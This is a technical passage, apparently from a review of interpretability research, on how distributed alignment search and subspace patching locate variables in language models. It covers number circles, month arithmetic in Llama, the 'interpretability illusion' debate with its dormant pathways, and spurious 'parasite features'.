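Suppose the seven days sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). If the block for the day holds only the horizontal coordinate, Thursday and Friday have the same value. Copying that value from a run on Friday into a run on Tuesday gives (−0.90, 0.78), which is closest to Thursday.

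Tilting the axis separates Thursday from Friday, but a one-dimensional swap still can't reach every day. For a given base, all its results lie on one straight line. Each day has a region of points closest to it, and no straight line crosses all seven regions. Swapping a two-dimensional block copies both coordinates, so the result is exactly the point for Friday.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix, which takes at least three dimensions. In the simplest version, two coordinates trace a circle once every ten numbers while a third rises steadily, so 3 and 13 have the same position on the circle but different heights. A one-dimensional search might find the height, which gives a number's rough size, and miss the circle, which gives its last digit. A block of three coordinates contains both. Each additional circle, with a different period,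 needs up to two more coordinates.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their probe projects the hidden state linearly onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. They trained it on 1,800 numbers and tested it on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, it got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. When they tried to read the whole number from a single circle, accuracy was below 1%.

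They then edited digits by reversing the sign of both coordinates, which moves a digit to the opposite side of its circle and so adds 5 to it. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They made the edit in layer 3 of Llama, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The output was exactly right 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Counting near misses raised these figures to between 47% and 50%. An edit that treated the number's size as a single direction was right less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also store the number in other ways, or pass some of the information on before layer 3.

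The probe is too simple to have produced the digits itself. The same kind of probe did much worse in other bases, usually no better than 20%, although base 5 was an exception. The models' mistakes are also evidence that they use digits, and this evidence doesn't depend on a probe. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right.

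In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue for non-linear maps by citing growing evidence that networks encode features non-linearly, including the onions, the helix and the digit circles. Of these three, only the onions support that argument. Levy and Geva used only linear operations on the hidden state, including the sign reversal. A rotation with large enough blocks could also isolate the circles and the helix, as long as other features stay out of their dimensions.

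### How Llama adds months

A model can also have a clear circular representation that it doesn't use in the calculation under study. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway round its circle of months. It treats weekdays and hours the same way.

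They found this with ordinary DAS, trying blocks of up to eight coordinates for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. The largest block usually worked best. At the last token of the question, the IIA for the starting month was close to 100% just before the feed-forward part of layer 18 and fell by about 80 points just after it. The IIA for the answer reached 100% after the same layer. The circle of months was present throughout at the token that names the month, but at the last token circular probes couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

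Feucht and colleagues then moved hidden states between tasks. Copying the relevant subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce *February*. Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. These swaps produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Even when the model got a month wrong, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

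These results are hard to attribute to the maps. Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately for each task, so a map that had only learned the answers to questions about months would not be expected to turn 14 into February. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that write to the relevant subspace. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

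The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on addition and could use them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the edits had to be ten times the natural size. So the model calculates with these circles rather than with the circle of months. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues if the model uses the calendar circles to identify the day or month in the question, not to add.

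### Curves between known points

Some recent work does use non-linear functions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied the same Llama model on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the hidden states in layer 28 for each answer, kept the 64 dimensions in which the states varied most, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the hidden state with points along this curve or along the straight line between the same two endpoints.

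Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention, so lower scores are better.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
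|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Unlike an alignment map from DAS, the curve is fitted only to the hidden states, not to the effects of interventions, so its good scores are independent evidence that the shape matters. Wurgaft and colleagues propose using coordinates along such curves as the units for causal analysis, partly because fitting them to naturally occurring hidden states would help exclude the degenerate maps in the 2025 theorem.

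But the results don't show that linear alignment maps fail. An interchange intervention goes directly to the source's value, so the path to it doesn't matter, and both paths end at the same hidden state. The fitted curve also lies within a 64-dimensional linear subspace. The experiments changed the model's final answers, whereas causal abstraction is mostly about intermediate variables, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

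The points between the days may not even mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama's hidden states around the circle of weekdays in layer 2 and found that the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, the change was smoother, perhaps because late layers represent the model's prediction rather than the day in the text.

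Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time as continuous, with early hours shifting a day towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a hidden state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. An equally large move off the circle, in the direction that separates late hours from early ones, changed the predicted hour by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the hidden states for weekdays formed seven clusters with few states between them.

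A linear map can't miss the average states for the seven days merely because they lie on a curve. Any seven points fit in a flat subspace of six dimensions, so a block of six coordinates can hold all the differences between those averages. The same is true of any variable with a small number of values, but it isn't guaranteed for a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature.

Even continuous quantities seem to need few dimensions in practice. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a few linear components describe the curves for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B well. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors in a large trained dictionary, broke the same curves into many pieces. When the concept was the calendar year, some dictionary vectors were active for one year in every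 ten, and others carried information about the decade. Testing these vectors one at a time could miss the year, although a DAS block covering the whole curve might find it.

Bhalla and colleagues model a hidden state as a sum of points on such curves, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. Their model allows the subspaces' dimensions to add up to more than the hidden state's, in which case some subspaces must overlap. A linear swap of one concept could then disturb another, for much the same reason that it fails on an onion. They present the model as an assumption that makes the problem tractable.

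None of these studies identifies a variable in a large language model that only a non-linear map can isolate. The closest evidence is the gains that Arad and colleagues reported for non-linear projections, but those gains are ambiguous.

### What a failed search shows

A linear search can fail because training got stuck or because the block was too small. Researchers can check for this by repeating the training with other random seeds and larger blocks. They can also run the same search on a similar network where it ought to succeed, as Csordás and colleagues did with the networks that couldn't peel. If the original search still fails after these checks, researchers can reasonably conclude that the network has no linear encoding of the variable at that layer and token. It may still have one elsewhere. At the last token in Llama, for example, the starting month is easy to isolate before the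 feed-forward part of layer 18 and hard to isolate just after it.

The network may also encode the variable non-linearly at the same place, as the small repeating networks did. Their final hidden state is the only link between the input and the output, so it must contain every token that they repeat correctly. For most intermediate variables, correct answers don't prove that the network represents the variable. If a linear search can't find the carry in two-digit addition, the network may encode the carry non-linearly, or it may get the sum without computing a carry.

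The RevNet results showed that a high score from a more flexible map wouldn't settle which of these is true. Csordás and colleagues had a better reason to believe in onion representations. They had seen the gates close gradually, which suggested a particular non-linear encoding. That encoding implied that networks unable to peel off its layers would have to store their tokens differently.

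## Subspace patching that activates dormant pathways

A linear search can also mislead when it succeeds. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching a single direction can change a network's output exactly as an algorithm predicts, even if the change reaches the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. They called this an interpretability illusion, a label that several of the researchers who developed DAS reject.

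### A network with three hidden neurons

The simplest example is a network that takes one number $x$, computes three hidden neurons and outputs one number:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

The output always equals $x$. The first neuron holds $x$, but its output weight is zero, so it can't affect the output. The second has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

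Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying $x$ from source to base should change the output from 1 to 5. Copying $h_3$ does this, since it gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Now patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve $h_3$ at all. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the length of this difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the base that far along $v$ adds (2, 2, 0):

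$$h' = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5.$$

The output is again 5. For any base $x$ and source $x'$, the second neuron becomes $(x'-x)/2$ and the third stays at $x$, so the output is $2\cdot(x'-x)/2 + x = x'$. The two patches therefore produce the same output for every pair of inputs. DAS can select either direction, and its loss is the same for both because it depends only on the output.

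Patching either neuron in $v$ alone does not change the output. Copying $h_1$ gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1, and copying $h_2$ replaces 0 with 0. Patching along $v$ changes the output because the difference in $h_1$ sets the size of the step, and part of that step moves $h_2$.

A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in this way. Makelov and colleagues prove that the transfer is largest when the two directions have equal weight, as they do in $v$. The weight of 2 on $h_2$ makes up for the lost half. General invertible linear maps, such as the amplifying map discussed earlier, have no such limit.

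### The part of a direction that the next layer ignores

The same thing can happen in a transformer's feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies its vector of neuron activations by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter vector, then adds the result to the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. In GPT-2 Small, $W$ turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything that follows.

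These dimensions form the null space of $W$, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form its row space. Any direction splits into a part in each, $v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}$. If $\Delta$ is the source's hidden state minus the base's, patching along $v$ changes the layer's output by

$$(v_{\text{null}}\cdot\Delta \;+\; v_{\text{row}}\cdot\Delta)\; W v_{\text{row}}.$$

The null-space part can influence only the size of the change, because $W v_{\text{null}}$ is zero. The row-space part determines its direction. The illusion arises under three conditions:

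- The source and base differ clearly along $v_{\text{null}}$, which is causally disconnected from the output.
- They hardly differ along $v_{\text{row}}$, which is dormant: values that occur in normal runs have little effect, though other values would have a large one.
- Moving along $v_{\text{row}}$ pushes the output towards the algorithm's answer.

This suggests two diagnostics. The first is to patch along the row-space part alone. If the effect largely disappears, the patch depended on a difference that the next layer ignores, while an effect that stays about the same is evidence against the illusion. The second is to project the hidden states of many inputs onto each part and see how well each projection separates the values of the variable, since a dormant part separates them poorly.

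### The order of names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues had analyzed in GPT-2 Small. In that analysis, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names into the residual stream at the last token. Other heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the right name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

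DAS nevertheless found a direction among that MLP's neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues measured its effect by the logit difference, the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. This difference averages about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1. A 100% reduction would mean the model gives neither name the higher logit on average, and a larger reduction means it gives the wrong name the higher logit on average. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template absent from training.

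| Patched part, layer 8, last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
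| Its part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Less than a third of that effect remained without the direction's null-space part. The second diagnostic led to the same conclusion, since the null-space part separated the two orders of names much better than the row-space part did. Patching 100 dimensions instead of one had the same problem. It reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% when the patch treated the null-space and row-space parts separately.

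The researchers also gave an MLP random weights and searched its neurons with DAS. They kept the real MLP in place so that the rest of the model still worked, and added to its output the change that each patch caused in the random MLP's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer had learned to represent the order of the names.

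They expect such directions in any unused MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream, because both conditions for the illusion should usually hold there. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, and its activation function usually preserves enough of the signal for some null-space direction to separate the inputs. The MLP can also write to nearly any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later components read.

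Makelov and colleagues accept the direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8 as genuine. No part of the residual stream is in the null space of everything that follows, so they used the 192 dimensions that three name-copying heads read as a stand-in for the row space. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions barely weakened the patch. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the signal's source made contributions to the direction that depended on the order of the names. These results are much stronger evidence than the score alone, but they were possible only because other researchers had already reverse-engineered the circuit.

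### Editing facts

The second case concerns factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP to change one answer into the other. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Rome*. The learned directions often succeeded, but their row-space parts did not, and patching the whole MLP barely changed the model's preference between the two answers.

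These patches are closely related to ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to edit facts in a model permanently. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. This rank-one edit adds $(b\cdot h)\,a$ to the layer's output for a hidden state $h$. A patch along $v$ adds $(v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$. Setting $a = (v\cdot\Delta)\,Wv$ and choosing $b$ so that $b\cdot h_{\text{base}} = 1$ gives an edit with exactly the same effect at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit also affects every other token, but in practice the difference in the model's predictions was negligible.

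Conversely, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on a single direction. Once they removed its null-space part, the intervention hardly raised the probability of the new answer.

Dormant pathways may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a fact can work in layers that don't seem to store it. An edit is supposed to change the model, so it can reasonably use a dormant pathway, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

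### The reply

In the main response, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a component in the null space does not prove a direction is unfaithful, because genuine representations commonly have one too. The hidden states that real inputs produce cover only part of the space, and there is no reason to expect that part to be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on the next layer.

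They illustrate this with the three-neuron network, whose output weights are (0, 2, 1). The direction for $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, patching along the row-space part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the direction would fail the first diagnostic even though Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

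That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. The row-space part is shorter than a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, although subspace patching normally uses unit vectors. Rescaling it gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Patching along that direction produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect returns. This contradicts their statement that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The diagnostic still fails in this network, because the row space is a single line. The spurious direction therefore has the same rescaled row-space part and also passes.

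The rescaled test can be informative when the next layer has many outputs. If the source and base differ exactly along $v$, patching along the rescaled row-space part has the same effect as patching along $v$, however much of $v$ lies in the null space. The null-space component therefore doesn't cause a loss of effect by itself, and a large loss suggests that the size of the step came from variation in some other direction. A genuine direction can still lose part of its effect if other features differ between source and base.

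Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in indirect object identification, and they count this as a failure to find anything. They consider the logit difference misleading because it can halve without any change in behaviour. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

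The example is correct but very different from this case. When the odds are 27 to 1, reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers them to about 6 to 1, a real change in the model's confidence. Makelov and colleagues also note that several heads write and read the signal, so changing a single component would rarely flip the answer. But the objection still shows that anyone who judged this direction by its IIA would have rejected it.

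The factual-recall directions did change answers, but the objection to them is that each was trained and tested on one pair of facts. The algorithm each direction fits is only "return the source's answer", which correctly describes any model that gives that answer. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, and they doubt that these directions would work for other facts.

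*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper, partly supports this view, suggesting that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. Overfitting can't fully explain the effect, though, because the MLP direction for the order of names still had its effect on unseen names and an unseen template.

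The two groups agree on where GPT-2 Small stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an IIA of 70%, compared with 4% for the best direction in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information.

### Whether an effect must use normal variation

The remaining disagreement is about whether a patch must work through variation that the network normally shows in order to reveal how the network works. Makelov and colleagues think it must. In the three-neuron network, the spurious patch sets $h_2$ to 2, although no input moves it from 0. Wu and colleagues reply that interchange interventions already use only values that real inputs produce, and that a successful patch is a discovery about a distributed representation.

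Requiring that some input could produce the patched hidden state doesn't distinguish the spurious patch from patching $h_3$, because it rules out both. Every input gives a state of the form $(x, 0, x)$, but the spurious patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$. Only patching $h_3$ keeps each neuron within its normal range, and this distinction depends on treating neurons as the relevant units.

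A rotation of the hidden state removes that difference. Both groups point out that the network can be rewritten with $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as one of its three coordinates. One suitable choice for the other two is $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. In these coordinates the hidden state and the output weights are

$$h = \left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2},\; -\tfrac{3x}{\sqrt6},\; 0\right), \qquad w = \left(\sqrt2,\; 0,\; \sqrt3\right).$$

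The first coordinate now carries $x$ to the output, the second varies but has no weight, and the third has a weight but never varies. The direction that seemed spurious now plays the role that $h_3$ had, and $h_3$ is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Wu and colleagues see this as a case of one network having several correct abstractions, which they consider normal in the theory.

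Makelov and colleagues answer that real models have parts that a rotation shouldn't mix. Turning their MLP direction into a genuine direction would require combining the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and attention heads and MLPs tend to have different functions. This is a reasonable reply for transformers, but it relies on facts about the architecture that aren't part of the definition of causal abstraction.

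They also consider another interpretation, in which the MLP does contain directions for the order of the names but their effects cancel. The three-neuron network allows this reading. With base 1 and source 5, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ raises the output by 4, and patching along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers it by 4. Patching both neurons together therefore does nothing. In GPT-2 Small, this would explain why the whole MLP has so little effect. (Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, a part can outdo the whole state only when the rest pushes the other way.)

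Makelov and colleagues can't rule this interpretation out, and they admit they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. They find it unlikely because nearly every MLP in such a position would have to contain a pair of strong features that cancel almost exactly. The experiment with random weights supports them, since those weights were never trained to represent anything. Wu and colleagues could still say, correctly, that patching such a direction shows what the network would do under that intervention, but this is a weaker claim than most researchers intend when they say a layer represents a variable.

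### Planted pathways

Neither group could check its interpretation against a model whose hidden pathways were known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such models by adding pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit switches on only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so the models' ordinary answers stay the same. Switching the pathways off after a patch shows whether the patch's success depended on them.

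They trained DAS with the pathways in place on two tasks, in which models choose *he* or *she* after a noun such as "king" or make verbs agree with their subjects. On the pronoun task, when the pathways produced visibly abnormal activity in individual neurons, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of successful patches. On the agreement task, the share of such patches was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS therefore often relies mainly on a dormant pathway when one is easy to use, though these pathways were designed to be easy to use.

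The planted pathways also weaken one of Makelov and colleagues' original recommendations, which is to run DAS in the residual stream because everything computed so far at that token has to pass through it. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream and still activated dormant units in later layers. A patched state's distance from natural hidden states was a poor indicator of whether the patch used a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded without one. This fits the distinction that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* draws between harmless departures from natural states and those that activate hidden pathways.

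Liu and Chen looked for natural cases in unmodified models by limiting every later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer. They counted a patch as suspicious if this limit reduced the patch's effect by more than a typical decision margin. For every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds, including ordinary DAS, were suspicious.

Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the direction in which the hidden states varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably spans several directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspicious. These may be natural dormant pathways, but they can't confirm this, partly because later layers may compensate when neurons are held within their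 limits.

The low rates elsewhere don't show how common the illusion is. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also didn't patch MLP neurons, where Makelov and colleagues expect most illusions. The check might miss those cases anyway. The spurious direction in GPT-2 Small makes the MLP write nearly the same signal that the attention heads normally write, so the later layers may respond to it as usual.

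## Spurious features that pass the test under linear maps

A dormant pathway is inactive in normal runs, but in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can also produce a spurious feature by joining two directions that are both active in normal runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz study a related effect, in which intervening on the directions that DAS learns often changes the output more than copying the whole hidden state does. They trace most of this excess to the loss that DAS minimises. Both papers are from 2026, and the measurements below are their own.

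### A gender neuron that seems to control verbs

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. A competent English model continues "The key next to the counter" with *is* and "The keys next to the counter" with *are*. At some layer, one direction of its hidden state controls this choice. A copy of the model has one extra neuron in that layer, with the value −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.

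A researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb, so that *is* follows "The man next to the counter" and *are* follows "The woman next to the counter". The relevant part of the hidden state is $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the new neuron's activation and $n$ is the position along the number direction. The model outputs *are* when $n$ is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is negative for both. For example, the man's state could be $(-1, -0.5)$ and the woman's $(1, -0.5)$.

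The two states differ by (2, 0). Patching the woman's state into the man's along the direction halfway between the two axes adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), and the model now outputs *are*. The opposite patch gives (0, −1.5), and the model outputs *is*. Gender appears to control the verb, although no part of the network takes input from the gender neuron.

A parasite feature needs two directions:

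- A **discriminative direction** separates inputs by some property. Hidden states with the property project onto it above a threshold $\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and those without it project below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
- A **steering direction** controls the output. The network gives one answer whenever the projection is above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and another whenever it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$.

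The alignment map uses a difference along the discriminative direction to move the hidden state along the steering direction, although the two directions are causally unrelated in the network. The network may routinely use the steering direction, and the discriminative direction may carry information that later layers use for something else. The patched state can therefore be one that the model often reaches from other inputs, so a check for abnormal activations could miss it.

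### How a linear map joins the two directions

The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. A steering direction must exist, a discriminative direction must exist, and the classes must be far enough apart compared with the variation inside each class. The last condition also requires that the two directions not be parallel. As a formula, it is

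$$\frac{\delta_{\text{steer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{max}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any hidden state and a steering threshold, and $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest absolute projection of any hidden state onto the steering direction. $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states of the same class.

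The inequality is easier to understand from the map itself. If the discriminative direction $\psi_D$ and the steering direction $\psi_S$ are perpendicular, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(\psi_D \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,(\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S).$$

The map measures the difference along $\psi_D$, multiplies it by $\lambda$, and moves the state that far along $\psi_S$. The factor $\lambda$ must be above the left-hand side of the inequality so that any difference between classes moves the state past the opposite steering threshold, and below the right-hand side so that differences within a class do not change the answer. Such a $\lambda$ exists when the inequality holds.

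Suppose masculine subjects have gender values from −0.3 to just below −0.2, and feminine subjects have values from just above 0.2 to 0.3. All have the value −2 along the number direction, and the model outputs *are* above 1 and *is* below −1. Then $\lambda$ must lie between 7.5 and 10. With $\lambda = 8$, copying from a feminine subject into a masculine one moves the state by at least 3.2, to 1.2 or higher, so the verb becomes plural. Copying from one masculine subject into another moves it by at most 0.8, so the verb stays singular.

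Copying from one woman into another also leaves the verb singular, yet the absurd algorithm requires *are*. The theorem as stated does not account for this case. Its proof shows that swaps within a class preserve the network's answer, which is sufficient only if that answer already agrees with the algorithm's. The theorem therefore also needs to assume, as the 2025 theorem does, that the network gives the algorithm's answers without interventions. A network that adds correctly satisfies this assumption for the carry in addition, but no competent English model satisfies it for gender and verb number. There, the map can reproduce only the swaps that should change the verb or leave it singular.

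For rotations, which have to measure and move along the same direction, Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem with stricter conditions:

$$\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}} + \varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}} < 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

The new term $\varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}}$ is the variation within a class along the steering direction. In the example, the gender values would have to be more than 3 away from zero instead of 0.2. A strong enough irrelevant signal can therefore pass the test even when the map is a rotation. The published proof patches along the difference of the two directions, which pushes the answer the wrong way, but patching along their sum works under the same conditions.

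### Gender, carrying and sentiment in trained models

To see whether training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with slightly richer maps. A richer map rotates the hidden state, then applies a two-by-two matrix with three free parameters to the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps the first of the two resulting coordinates.

The gender hypothesis was tested on Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model, by patching at the last token of the subject. Training used 400 sentence pairs and testing used 50 others. The richer map had a strong effect across layers, while the rotation's effect was weaker and less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5B, the richer map multiplied the odds of the required verb form by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps reached a factor of about 12. The rotation therefore produced a sizeable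 effect for a rule that English doesn't have.

The second task tests a hypothesis that researchers take seriously. When people add 27 and 64, the units sum to 11, so they carry a one into the tens. The benchmark MIB had proposed this carry as a high-level variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but rotations could not isolate it. Copying the variable from the source 18 + 11, which has no carry, into the base 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. After training on 34,400 pairs, the richer map succeeded on new examples far more often than the rotation.

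This might mean that the carry needs a richer map. To find out, Sutter and colleagues plotted the two coordinates that the extra matrix acts on. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, singular prompts sat in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. Prompts with and without a carry were cleanly separated, but both groups sat in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when a prompt moved in the perpendicular direction.

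An invertible linear map can make any two non-parallel directions perpendicular, so the right angle in the plot is not decisive. The position of the prompts matters more. Copying only the first coordinate from the source changes the answer, but copying both would move a prompt to the position of the source's class and leave the answer unchanged. If this plane held the carry in a form that the network used, copying the whole plane should change the answer too.

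They also removed the plane from the hidden state in layer 20, where the map had worked best. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Over ten trials, removing random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The model hardly needs the plane, though later layers may compensate for its loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Layer 20 is also late for a carry. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons in layer 18 do much of this model's addition, so the model may no longer need the carry by layer 20.

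In a further, more persuasive control, the same kind of map was trained to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No sensible method of addition works like that, yet the maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. A high score for 10 is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a carry.

Spurious maps can also work on new words. In a review task, a map in Llama-3.1-8B made the topic control the sentiment. Copying from a sentence about food into one about entertainment pushed the model from "positive" towards "negative", even when both sentences were positive. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, these swaps made the required label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

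### What "causally unrelated" means

The definition of a parasite feature depends on two directions being causally unrelated, a term Sutter and colleagues leave informal. They suggest two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. First, the concepts should be unrelated in the training data, so that a competent model has no reason to connect them. Second, moving along the discriminative direction shouldn't shift the point along the steering direction where the output changes.

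The first condition works for gender and verb number because we know English grammar. It can't determine whether the carry is spurious, because in arithmetic a carry does change the tens digit. The second condition is closer to an experimental test, but many directions may separate the same inputs, and showing that one of them doesn't affect the output doesn't rule out an effect from the others.

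Sutter and colleagues accept this. They treat parasitism as a property of a particular map, network and algorithm, and note that the network could still represent the carry in another way, such as non-linearly. The concept is clear enough to show that a perfect score doesn't suffice. It is incomplete as a general criterion for rejecting maps, because applying it requires knowing which directions the network connects, which is what researchers run the search to find out.

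### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

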